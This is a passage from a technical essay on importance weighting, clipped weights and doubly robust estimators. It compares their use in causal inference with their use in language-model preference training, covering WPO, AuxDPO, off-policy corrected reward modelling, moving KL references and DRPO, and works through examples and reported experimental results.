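| Same number of A-B pairs for each prompt | 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Pairs from the reference policy | 84% | 1.52 | 1.28 |
| The same pairs with WPO weights at the start of training | 97% | 1.90 | 1.81 |

The fitted differences are smaller than the averages because the logistic function is curved, but they respond to the weights in the same way. Fitting a model that can represent the true reward is like estimating a treatment effect that is the same for everyone, or estimating a separate effect for each group. If the model is misspecified, fitting it is like summarising varying effects with a single number, which then depends on the weights. WPO multiplies by $p(1-p)$ a second time, which moves this fit further from the equally weighted one.

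An overlap-weighted effect is always an average of real effects, so it lies between the smallest and the largest. If a treatment helps everyone, no choice of weights can make it look harmful, but there is no similar guarantee for the best-fitting reward in weighted preference optimization.

### Three responses and one parameter

The earlier three-response case from Gopalan and colleagues shows how badly this can go wrong. The responses have true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The one-parameter model starts at $\theta=0$ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so DPO's implied rewards are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0, up to a constant. No value of $\theta$ fits all three comparisons, because $\beta\theta$ must be 1 for the first response to beat the third by 1, but $-0.5$ for the second to beat the first by 1.

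DPO's solution depends on how often each pair appears. Gopalan and colleagues describe the extreme cases. The table gives exact solutions for $\beta=1$ with unlimited labels.

| Comparisons in the data | $\theta$ | First response | Second (best) | Third | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Only first against third | 1.00 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
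| 90% first against third, 5% each of the others | 0.60 | 54% | 16% | 30% | 1.87 |
| Equal numbers of each | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| Only first against second | −0.50 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |

DPO prefers the wrong response when more than about 65% of the comparisons are between the first and third responses and the other two pairs are equally common. The fitted reward can therefore rank the second response below the first even when the data include many direct comparisons between them and the second wins most of these.

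WPO would make the 90% case slightly worse. As the policy moves towards the first response and away from the second, comparisons between the first and the third gain weight relative to the others. Training settles at $\theta\approx0.84$, where the best response has a probability of 12% instead of 16%. Ackermann and colleagues' condition fails here even though the reference policy is uniform, because the imbalance comes from how the labelled pairs were chosen. To remove it, the weights would have to divide by the frequency of each pair.

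Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which addresses the misfit instead of the weights. During training, it adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each response in the data. A penalty keeps these numbers close to combinations that, to a first approximation, would not change which policy maximises the KL-penalised objective. In the three-response case, the first and second responses must receive the same number. Adding 1.5, 1.5 and 0 to the implied rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 gives 1, 2 and 0, which are the true rewards minus 1. All three comparisons now fit exactly, so their frequencies no longer matter and the policy favours the second response. The approximation is accurate when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference.

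They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. One would expect this large gain if misspecification were holding DPO back. But MMLU-Pro scores answers as right or wrong, so the gain is only indirect evidence that AuxDPO recovers the labellers' preferences more accurately.

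## Reweighting the reward model towards the current policy

WPO weights comparisons by their probability under the current policy but doesn't account for their probability under the original policy. Ackermann and colleagues use the full importance weight, which accounts for both, and apply it to a separate reward model instead of to DPO. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, trains the policy for a while and then refits the reward model to the same comparisons, without collecting new labels. The refit gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write than the original policy was.

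### Why the first reward model goes out of date

Suppose responses to a prompt are short, medium or long, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The reward model cannot represent these rewards, because it adds the same amount for each step up in length. The starting policy gives the three responses probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%, so most comparisons between responses of different lengths are between short and medium ones, and the medium ones usually win. Even with unlimited comparisons, the best-fitting reward rises by 0.56 per step and ranks long responses highest.

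Training on this reward shifts the policy towards long responses, and its probabilities might become 5%, 45% and 50%. If the comparisons had come from this later policy, the best-fitting reward would fall by 0.56 per step. The original reward model's slope therefore has the wrong sign for most of what the policy now writes, and more comparisons from the starting policy would not correct it.

Ackermann and colleagues describe overoptimization as covariate shift under misspecification. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs (here, responses) changes while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Because standard training never updates the reward model's fit, it may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training.

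Refitting does not guarantee the best policy either, as they acknowledge. In the example, the refitted model would push the policy back towards short responses. No slope ranks the medium response first, so refitting can stop the drift to one extreme without identifying the best response.

Weighting has a similar effect in the penicillin data if an analyst fits a single recovery rate to everyone who takes penicillin. It lowers the fitted rate from 79% to 74%, but it would not change separate rates for the two groups of patients.

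### The weight of a pair

Let $\pi_1$ be the starting policy and $\pi_i$ the current one. The probability of a particular labelled comparison is the product of the probability of the prompt, the probabilities of the two responses, and the chance that the labeller prefers the winner. Dividing its probability under $\pi_i$ by its probability under $\pi_1$ gives

$$w=\frac{P(x)\,\pi_i(a_+\mid x)\,\pi_i(a_-\mid x)\,P(a_+\succ a_-\mid x)}{P(x)\,\pi_1(a_+\mid x)\,\pi_1(a_-\mid x)\,P(a_+\succ a_-\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_i(a_+\mid x)\,\pi_i(a_-\mid x)}{\pi_1(a_+\mid x)\,\pi_1(a_-\mid x)}.$$

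The prompt and the labeller's choice cancel out of the weight because neither depends on the policy. The weight is therefore the same whichever response won, and it would not change the target of a reward model that could represent the true reward. Unlike WPO's weight, it requires the starting policy's probabilities, so it can't be used on comparisons whose responses came from unknown models.

In the example with three lengths, the weights of the short, medium and long responses are 0.1, 1 and 10.

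| Pair | Share of the comparisons | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and medium | 45% | 0.1 | 4.5% |
| Medium and long | 4.5% | 10 | 45% |
| Short and long | 5% | 1 | 5% |

The remaining pairs contain two responses of the same length and do not affect the slope. After weighting, the shares match those the later policy would produce, so the fit has the correct slope. But the slope is estimated less precisely, because weighting reduces the about 5,450 pairs with different lengths, out of 10,000, to an effective sample size of about 650. Most of the information comes from the 450 comparisons between medium and long responses.

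The weight of a pair is the product of its two response weights. If the two responses are independent, the mean squared pair weight is the square of the mean squared response weight. In the earlier case where training raises a rare response's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, the mean squared weight is about 25 for single responses and about 640 for pairs. An average over 10,000 weighted pairs is then about as precise as an average over 16 pairs from the new policy.

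This figure is too pessimistic for the reward difference in that case. Nearly all of the 640 comes from pairs that contain the rare response twice. Such a pair has a weight of 2,500 and occurs about once in 10,000 pairs, but it carries no information about the difference. The roughly 198 useful pairs all have the same weight, so weighting neither helps nor harms the fit. With more prompts and responses, the useful pairs also differ in weight, as in the example with three lengths.

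### A bound that grows with the largest weight

Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on how far the weighted fit can fall short of the best possible fit on the current policy's responses. Let $W$ be the largest possible pair weight, $C$ the largest possible loss on one comparison and $N$ the number of comparisons. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_i(\tilde\theta)-L_i(\theta^*)\le 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N+WC\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

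Here $L_i$ is the average loss on comparisons from the current policy, $\tilde\theta$ is the weighted fit, and $\theta^*$ is the best fit. $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the reward model could fit random labels on $N$ comparisons. For standard types of model, this complexity shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, so the weighted fit is consistent, while an unweighted fit generally is not.

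Both terms are proportional to $W$. The second term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so if $W$ grows tenfold, keeping that term constant takes a hundred times as many comparisons. In the two-response case $W$ is 2,500. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the loss is at most about 2.1. With 10,000 comparisons and $\delta=0.05$, the second term alone is then about 144, so the bound provides no information.

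For long responses $W$ can be far larger still.

A bound can depend on a typical weight instead of the largest one. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the error in a policy's estimated value using the reward model's error on its training distribution and the chi-squared coverage coefficient. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error under the new policy is at most the root mean squared error on the training distribution multiplied by the square root of the mean squared weight. The second factor is about 5 in the two-response case, so an error of 0.1 could grow to at most 0.5. However, this bound applies to an ordinary reward model, and it shows how much the shift can increase the error but doesn't correct it.

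### Flattened, relative and truncated weights

Besides truncation, statisticians have two other common ways to make weights less variable. Flattening raises each weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. Relative weighting divides by a mixture of the two distributions:

$$w_\alpha=\frac{P_1}{\alpha P_0+(1-\alpha)P_1},$$

where $P_0$ is the distribution that produced the data and $P_1$ the one of interest. A relative weight can't exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 10 when $\alpha=0.9$.

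The table shows each method applied to single responses in the two-response case, with 10,000 observations. The new policy gives the rare response half the time, so a weighted share of 50% for that response would match the policy.

| Weights | Weighted share of the rare response | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10,000 |
| Full importance weights | 50% | 400 |
| Truncated at 10 | 17% | 2,870 |
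| Relative, $\alpha=0.9$ | 14% | 3,740 |
| Flattened, $\eta=0.5$ | 9% | 6,000 |
| Flattened, $\eta=0.001$ | 1% | 10,000 |

All of these methods gain precision by fitting the reward to a distribution of responses between those of the old and new policies. If $\eta$, $\alpha$ or the cap stays fixed, more data will not move that distribution closer to the new policy's. With relative weights, the distribution is proportional to $P_0P_1/(\alpha P_0+(1-\alpha)P_1)$. This is the overlap population, which medical researchers already use, for a study in which a share $1-\alpha$ of the patients come from $P_1$ and the rest from $P_0$. This equivalence is an inference from the two formulas.

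Causal researchers worry about large weights for the same reason. *Stable Probability Weighting* (Karapakula, 2023) retells a story by the statistician Debabrata Basu about a circus owner who wants to know the total weight of his elephants. The circus statistician proposes to choose one elephant at random, using extreme selection probabilities, and divide its weight by its chance of selection. He loses his job. If that chance were 1 in 5,000, the estimate would be 5,000 times the elephant's weight.

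Researchers disagree about how to describe the usual fixes. Liu and colleagues treat truncation as adding bias to the estimate of the original target, while Karapakula groups heavy trimming and winsorising (replacing extreme propensity scores with a threshold) with methods that change the estimand. Matsouaka and Zhou describe thresholds such as the 5th and 95th percentiles of the weights as somewhat arbitrary, often driven by the sample, and open to cherry-picking.

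For treatment effects, "bias" is often the better description of what capping introduces. When the analyst caps the penicillin weights at 10, the penicillin group represents 900 people and the other group 1,000. Even if the weights are rescaled within each group, people with an allergy record make up 11% of the penicillin group and 20% of the other, so the difference between the groups is not the average effect for any set of patients. Trimming and overlap weights do give such an average. In a reward model, both responses in a pair share one weight, so capping still gives a valid fit, but to a different mix of pairs than intended.

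### A power of 0.001

In all their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues set $\eta=0.001$ and $\alpha=0.9$. With flattening alone, a pair that is $e^{50}$ times as likely under the current policy as under the starting one would have a weight of $e^{0.05}$, or about 1.05. The combined formula in the appendix, $w_\alpha^\eta$, takes the relative weight first and then flattens it. The relative weight is at most 10, so the final weight is at most $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A pair that has become $e^{50}$ times less likely still has a weight of about 0.95.

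This is almost no reweighting. With flattening alone, one pair counts twice as much as another only if their log ratios differ by about 693. The appendix justifies the setting by saying that responses in the chatbot task have 106 tokens, so $\eta=0.001$ approximately gives the geometric mean of the token ratios. But the geometric mean over 106 tokens requires a power of 1/106, or about 0.009, and the mean over both responses in a pair requires about 0.005. A power of 0.001 would correspond to 1,000 tokens.

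The appendix also varies the settings for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained for two rounds. The win rate was 64.4% for ordinary PPO, 74.4% with the main settings and 74.3% without relative weighting. Larger powers gave 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03. A log ratio of 50 gives a weight of 4.5 at a power of 0.03, so these settings range from almost no reweighting to a substantial amount. All of them beat PPO, but there is no sign that stronger weights help more.

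Full weights did work in a much smaller problem, where the policy chose a point in a square, the true reward had many peaks, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. The reward model became less accurate on the policy's own choices as training went on, and ordinary PPO stopped improving. Refitting the reward model with full weights after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds. This supports the theory for a two-dimensional choice, where the weights are manageable.

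### Results on summaries and chat

For the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues replaced human labellers with an 8-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label about 278,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They later used the gold model to compare the trained language models' responses with reference responses. The tasks were TL;DR summaries and a shortened version of AlpacaFarm, a set of chatbot instructions. Qwen 2.5 in the table is another family of open models.

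| Task and model | DPO | Standard method | Corrected, two rounds | Corrected, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

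The standard method is PPO for every model except the largest, which uses GRPO, a related algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the corrected method with three rounds, so the gain there is clear. The other rows are single runs, and the gains on AlpacaFarm are small. WPO beat DPO in only three of the six settings, although Ackermann and colleagues call its improvement consistent.

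They also repeated the 1-billion-parameter summary experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, as both labeller and judge. The win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 62.9% with two rounds and 70.4% with three. The gain therefore does not depend on one particular gold model. Three rounds took 653 minutes, only modestly longer than the 549 for PPO.

### Moving the KL reference

Besides refitting the reward model, the corrected method also replaces the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy after each round. The stated reason is that the refitted reward model should be accurate near the current policy, so the penalty should keep the next policy close to the current one. The method also resets the optimiser and the value network, which PPO uses to predict rewards. Single runs with Pythia 1B on TL;DR test some of these changes separately.

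| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets of the optimiser and value network | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moved KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model gains 7.9 points, which is nearly all of the 9.0-point gain from two rounds of the full method and about two thirds of the 12.1-point gain from three. Ackermann and colleagues do not state how many times the reference moved in this run, so it is unclear which comparison is the right one. With one run per method, the 1.1-point difference from two rounds could easily be chance, and even the 4.2-point difference from three is uncertain.

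If the remaining difference is real, the weights are not the only possible cause. Suppose that every round reaches the optimum of its penalised objective. Each round then multiplies the previous policy by $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $m$ rounds with reward models $r_1,\dots,r_m$ the policy is

$$\pi_{m+1}(a\mid x)\propto\pi_1(a\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r_1(x,a)+\dots+r_m(x,a)}{\beta}\right).$$

This is the best policy for the average of the $m$ reward models, with a penalty of strength $\beta/m$. Averaging can cancel errors that differ between reward models, even if all of them train on the same data with equal weights. This explanation is an inference from the formula, though Ackermann and colleagues cite studies in which groups of reward models improved alignment. Refitting the reward model without weights would test it, but their ablation does not include such a run.

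By the same formula, moving the reference weakens the penalty and so changes the target. With a single reward model, five rounds at $\beta=0.3$ have the same optimum as one long run at $\beta=0.06$. Weakening the penalty alone did not work as well when Ackermann and colleagues tested PPO with $\beta$ at five values from 0.05 down to 0.001. It improved the gold score, but no value matched the full method, either in its best score or in its score at a given KL divergence.

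Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They moved the reference at regular intervals but never reweighted or refitted the reward model. On TL;DR with a tuned penalty, this raised GRPO's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B and from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B. It did not raise the win rate for the larger of two Qwen models (82.5% before and 82.0% after). Tuned GRPO's 68.5% with a fixed reference also suggests that the 47.3% for PPO at 2.8 billion parameters was a weak baseline, though the algorithms differ.

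They also compared a run at $\beta=0.06$ with a run at $\beta=0.3$ whose reference moved. At the point where the formula predicts equal optima, the two runs had similar scores under the learned reward model, but the run with the moving reference had a much higher gold score. Gradually lowering $\beta$ at the same rate, with the reference fixed, narrowed the difference in gold score but did not eliminate it.

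Since the optima are the same in theory, the benefit must come from the route that training takes. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues propose that long training within each round leads to flat regions, where small changes to the policy hardly affect its reward, and that reward models tend to be more accurate there. In a run with Pythia 1B, the size of the gradient, the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's error on the policy's own responses all fell together late in each round. But the theory assumes continuous actions instead of text, and the benefit is inconsistent in practice. On AlpacaFarm, moving the reference gave a higher win rate than a fixed reference for one of three sizes of Qwen 2.5 (17.4% against 16.9%) and a lower one for the other two (27.1% against 27.6%, and 49.2% against 52.8%).

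The experiments support the whole procedure better than they support reweighting itself. In theory, reweighting would shift the reward model's fit towards the current policy's responses, but the procedure that produced the gains barely changed the fit and loosened the penalty.

### Truncated weights in policy updates

Importance weights are more common in the policy update, where they correct for responses being generated by an out-of-date copy of the policy or by slightly different software. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) weights each token by the ratio of its probabilities in training and in generation, capped at 2. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) also uses a capped ratio and credits the technique to a 1998 paper by the economist James Heckman and colleagues.

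Weighting tokens separately avoids the enormous variance of whole-response weights, and *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes it as standard practice. Token-level weighting is an approximation even without a cap, because a token's ratio leaves out how likely the preceding text was. Capping the weights adds further bias, though algorithms can correct for it. *EPIC* (2026) notes that ACER, an earlier reinforcement learning method, combines truncated weights with a bias correction.

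Whole-response weights also provide a check on the data. Their expected average is 1, and *Advantage Matching* (2026) treats the deviations it observes during training as a sign of mismatch and sampling bias. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) proposes using each batch's effective sample size to guide how much to rely on old samples. Developers can also discard samples instead of weighting them, which resembles trimming. Li (2025), in *Rollout Correction*, documents a training library that offers both options.

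Truncated weights do not always stabilise training. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), both runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model diverged despite the weights when they used BF16, a low-precision 16-bit number format. Switching to FP16, a more precise 16-bit format, greatly reduced the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities and made training stable. Adding truncated weights then made no noticeable difference to the remaining mismatch.

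## Doubly robust estimators and clipped weights

Capping a weight discards part of what an observation contributes. A doubly robust estimator limits the loss by starting from a model's prediction for everyone and using the weighted data only to correct it. For the mean outcome if everyone had the treatment, the estimator is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\left[\hat m(X_i)+\frac{A_i\,\big(Y_i-\hat m(X_i)\big)}{\hat e(X_i)}\right],$$

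where $\hat m(x)$ is the predicted outcome of a treated patient with characteristics $x$. The second term takes the residuals of treated patients (what happened minus what the model predicted) and weights them by one over the estimated propensity.

### Why one right model is enough

Let $m(x)$ and $e(x)$ be the true mean outcome and the true propensity. The prediction for patients with characteristics $x$ is wrong by $\hat m(x)-m(x)$. A share $e(x)$ of these patients have the treatment, their residuals average $m(x)-\hat m(x)$, and the weighting divides by $\hat e(x)$. Adding the correction to the prediction therefore leaves an average error of

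$$\big(\hat m(x)-m(x)\big)\left(1-\frac{e(x)}{\hat e(x)}\right),$$

which is zero if either model is right.

In the penicillin data, the true recovery rate on penicillin is 74%. Suppose one analyst wrongly predicts the same recovery rate for everyone, and another wrongly assumes all patients have the same propensity, 0.41.

| Recovery model | Propensity model | Prediction | Correction | Estimate |
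|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 79.3% | −5.3 points | 74% |
| Right | Wrong | 74% | 0 | 74% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 79.3% | 0 | 79.3% |

One more recovery among the ten patients with an allergy record who took penicillin would still change the estimate in the first row as much as it would change the plain weighting estimate.

Double robustness is a large-sample property, and when overlap is poor it can help little in a sample of ordinary size. In *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, Yang, Thomas and Li (2026) simulated studies of 500 people with a true treatment effect of 1. In their poor-overlap setting with 40% of people treated, 36% of propensity scores were below 0.05 or above 0.95. The table gives the root mean squared error of the doubly robust estimate.

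| Models | Good overlap | Poor overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Only the outcome model right | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Only the propensity model right | 0.14 | 2.11 |
| Both wrong | 0.36 | 1.07 |

In a simulation with poor overlap and a wrong outcome model, using a correct propensity model made the estimate worse, because the true propensities gave more extreme weights, which multiplied large prediction errors. Trimming at 0.05 reduced the error from 2.11 to 0.19. But the simulated treatment had the same effect on everyone, so the change in population from trimming could not change the true average effect.

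### What a cap does to the correction

Dorn (2025), in *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?*, distinguishes trimming the population from trimming the weights. Trimming the weights keeps every patient's prediction in the average and drops only the extreme weighted residuals, so the analyst is still trying to estimate the original target.

The table shows how estimated recovery on penicillin changes when the analyst with the wrong recovery model and the right propensities clips weights above 10.

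| Weights above 10 | Plain weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 74% | 74% |
| Clipped to 10 | 69% | 76.9% |
| Set to zero | 64% | 79.9% |

The recovery model overestimates recovery by 29 points for patients with an allergy record. Clipping replaces their propensity of 0.05 with 0.1, so the factor $1-e/\hat e$ becomes one half, and half of the error remains. These patients are a fifth of the population, so the total bias is 2.9 points. Setting the weights to zero would leave the whole error and double the bias to 5.8 points.

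Dorn shows that this bias, unlike that of an ordinary doubly robust estimator, is not a product of two estimation errors. It therefore remains even when the propensity is known exactly. It vanishes only if the outcome model is accurate for the clipped patients, or if the threshold falls as the sample grows so that fewer and fewer patients are clipped.

Ma and colleagues simulated 10,000 difference-in-differences studies, each with 10,000 people and a true effect of zero. Such a study compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one, here to estimate the average effect on the treated. Each untreated person's weight is proportional to $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of being in the treated group, so the weights become very large when $p$ is close to 1. In these simulations, between 5% and 10% of the untreated people had an estimated $p$ above 0.95.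 Ma and colleagues counted how many of the 95% confidence intervals contained zero.

| Trimming threshold | Outcome model wrong, trimmed | Outcome model wrong, trimmed and corrected | Propensity model wrong, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 93.8% | 75.6% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| 0.025 | 87.9% | 94.9% | 95.1% |
| 0.05 | 71.1% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| 0.10 | 33.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

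Double robustness should keep the intervals valid when the propensity model is correct but the outcome model is wrong. After trimming at 0.10, however, only a third of the intervals contain the true value. When the outcome model is correct, trimming does no harm and even corrects the intervals' coverage, because the dropped residuals average zero.

### Reconstructing what trimming removed

The third column of the table shows the correction that Ma and colleagues propose, which is easiest to follow for the mean outcome under treatment. Let $R=A\,(Y-\hat m(X))$, so $R$ is the residual for a treated person and zero for an untreated one, and let $\xi(s)$ be the average of $R$ among people whose propensity is $s$. These people contribute $\xi(s)/s$ on average to the doubly robust correction term, and trimming at a threshold $h$ discards the contributions of everyone with $s<h$.

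If either model is right, $\xi(0)=0$. With a right propensity model, nobody at $s=0$ has the treatment, so $R$ is zero for all of them. With a right outcome model, the residuals average zero at every propensity. Close to zero, a smooth $\xi(s)$ is therefore roughly a straight line through the origin, and $\xi(s)/s$ is roughly its slope, an ordinary finite number. The procedure has four steps:

1. Drop the weighted residuals of people with propensities below $h$. Ma and colleagues recommend 0.05.
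2. Fit $R$ as a cubic function of the propensity, using the whole sample. Nothing is divided by a small number here, so no single person dominates.
3. Take the slope of the fitted curve at a propensity of zero.
4. Multiply the slope by the share of the sample with propensities below $h$, and add the result to the trimmed estimate.

When the propensity model is right, the slope is the average amount by which the outcome model underpredicts for people with propensities near zero. Suppose 10% of people have propensities below 0.05 and the outcome model's predicted recovery rate for them is 20 percentage points too high. Trimming then leaves the estimate 2 points too high. The slope is −0.2, so the fourth step subtracts those 2 points.

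In practice, Ma and colleagues apply the same correction to the sums that normalise the weights. They find that higher-order versions, which use the curvature as well as the slope, do worse in samples of realistic size. Their theory requires $h$ to shrink as the sample grows, at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ for the version above, because at a fixed $h$ the straight line is only an approximation. They advise plotting the estimate against $h$ and treating large changes in the estimate between $h = 0.03$ and $h = 0.10$ as a warning.

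In their main application, they examined whether expanding Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, reduced deaths among adults aged 20 to 64. They compared counties in states that expanded it between 2009 and 2019 with counties in states that did not, adjusting for six characteristics such as poverty and unemployment. For some comparison counties, the estimated probability of being in an expanding state was close to 1. The usual doubly robust estimator gave 95% confidence bands that were 68 deaths per 100,000 people wide on average, too wide to guide policy. Trimming and correcting narrowed them to 17, although it dropped at most 3.3% of the comparison observations for any group and year. Both sets of bands include zero, but the narrower ones rule out large effects in either direction.

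In another application, to retirement savings accounts, two households with weights of about 31 and 98 reversed the sign of the estimate. The standard method estimated that holding an account reduced financial assets by \$13,042 (standard error \$16,223), while the new method estimated an increase of \$8,864 (standard error \$2,471). Ma and colleagues attribute most of this gain in precision to trimming itself. Nobody knows the true effect in either application, so the evidence that the correction removes bias comes from the simulations.

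Dorn also keeps the ATE as the target, but clips at a threshold that adapts to the data. The rule uses only treatments and estimated propensities, so an analyst can fix the threshold before looking at outcomes. In simulations with very weak overlap, the 95% intervals contained the true value 93.5% of the time with 10,000 people and 95.3% with 100,000. In the right heart catheterization data, the rule gave a threshold of 0.068 for patients unlikely to have the procedure. The estimated increase in mortality for all patients was 6.1 percentage points (standard error 1.8), compared with 5.8 (1.7) after ordinary trimming, so keeping the original population made the estimate only slightly less precise.

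### From outcomes to comparisons

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) applies double robustness to language models, using numerical ratings of single texts. Its objective adds the predicted rating of the new model's texts to the weighted residuals of texts people rated. If a crowdsourcing platform assigns texts to readers at random, the probability of each text in the data is known, so a wrong rating model causes no bias. Lin and colleagues consider limited overlap unlikely to be a problem in practice, partly because developers often fine-tune a model on the same kind of text first. Their argument is reasonable for probabilities of exactly zero, but fine-tuning does not prevent very large weights.

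Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, extended the idea to comparisons. Their method, doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), needs a preference model $\hat g(x,a,b)$, which predicts the chance that a labeller prefers response $a$ to response $b$. It also needs an estimate of the reference policy, $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The quantity it estimates is the probability that a response from the new policy $\pi$ beats one from the reference policy. For a logged pair $(a_1,a_2)$, let $Z$ be 1 if the labeller chose $a_1$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat w(a)=\pi(a\mid x)/\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)$. Each comparison contributes

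$$\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,a,a_j)\big]+\frac12\big(\hat w(a_1)-\hat w(a_2)\big)\big(Z-\hat g(x,a_1,a_2)\big).$$

The first part is the preference model's prediction of how often responses sampled from the new policy would beat the two logged ones. The second part corrects this prediction. If labellers choose $a_1$ more often than the preference model predicts, the estimate rises when the new policy favours $a_1$ over $a_2$ and falls when it favours $a_2$.

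Xu and colleagues prove that the bias is at most a constant times the product of the error in $\hat g$ and the relative error in $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They also bound how far a trained policy falls short of the best one. PPO's bound contains the reward model's error by itself, DPO's contains the reference policy's error by itself, and DRPO's contains only the product of the two errors.

All of this assumes that $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi/\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$ never exceed some constant. The main results omit this constant, but in the proofs the bound on the bias grows in proportion to it, and the constant can be enormous for whole responses. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratios can have high variance when the two policies differ substantially, and that clipping only partly solves this.

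During training they clip the ratio to between 0.04 and 2.5, a range they call "fairly casual (and wide)". They hold the clipped ratio fixed when computing gradients, so a response outside the range still influences the update, but less. The range is narrow for a whole response: a 100-token response reaches the upper limit once its tokens are, on average, about 0.9% more likely than under the reference policy.

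### Experiments with films, summaries and dialogue

Xu and colleagues tested double robustness directly on a task in which they knew both the labelling rule and the policy that wrote the responses. They fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters to continue IMDb film reviews and used it as the reference policy. A sentiment classifier provided the rewards, and the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model. They then trained a second model with DPO. Its true probability of beating the reference policy was 0.681.

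They estimated this probability with the preference model and the reference policy each either right or deliberately wrong. The wrong preference model gave random numbers between 0 and 1, and the wrong reference policy was the model before fine-tuning. Over 500 simulations, the estimator had by far the largest error when both components were wrong, and that error hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons. The error was much smaller when either component was right, and close to zero at 1,500 comparisons when both were.

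They repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Comparisons | Both right | Wrong preference model | Wrong reference policy | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.067 | 0.265 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.069 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.043 |
| 3,000 | 0.0004 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.046 |

With a wrong preference model, the error levels off at about 0.017 instead of falling towards zero. If the variance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons, the lasting bias is roughly 0.12. Clipping could cause this bias, but Xu and colleagues do not test that. They capped the ratios at 100 when the reference policy was right and at 40 when it was wrong, choosing higher caps than in training "to better demonstrate" double robustness. The test therefore provides little evidence about the estimator with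 a cap of 2.5.

For summarization, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR and used GPT-4o mini to judge the results. DRPO beat both PPO and DPO. Its win rate against seven variants of DPO ranged from 57.5% (ORPO) to 98.5% (IPO). The DPO variants mostly used default settings, so the most lopsided results may partly reflect poor tuning.

The dialogue experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and HH, a dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. DRPO with a Bradley-Terry preference model won 57% of comparisons with PPO and performed about as well as DPO. DRPO did best with a more general preference model, which does not assume that each response has a single reward.

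These results support DRPO as a training method, but they do not isolate the benefit of the weighted correction. Unlike DPO, DRPO also samples new responses throughout training and computes its KL penalty on them. PPO does both, so it is the fairer comparison. Training DRPO with and without the correction would test its benefit more directly.

### Beating the reference policy or maximising reward

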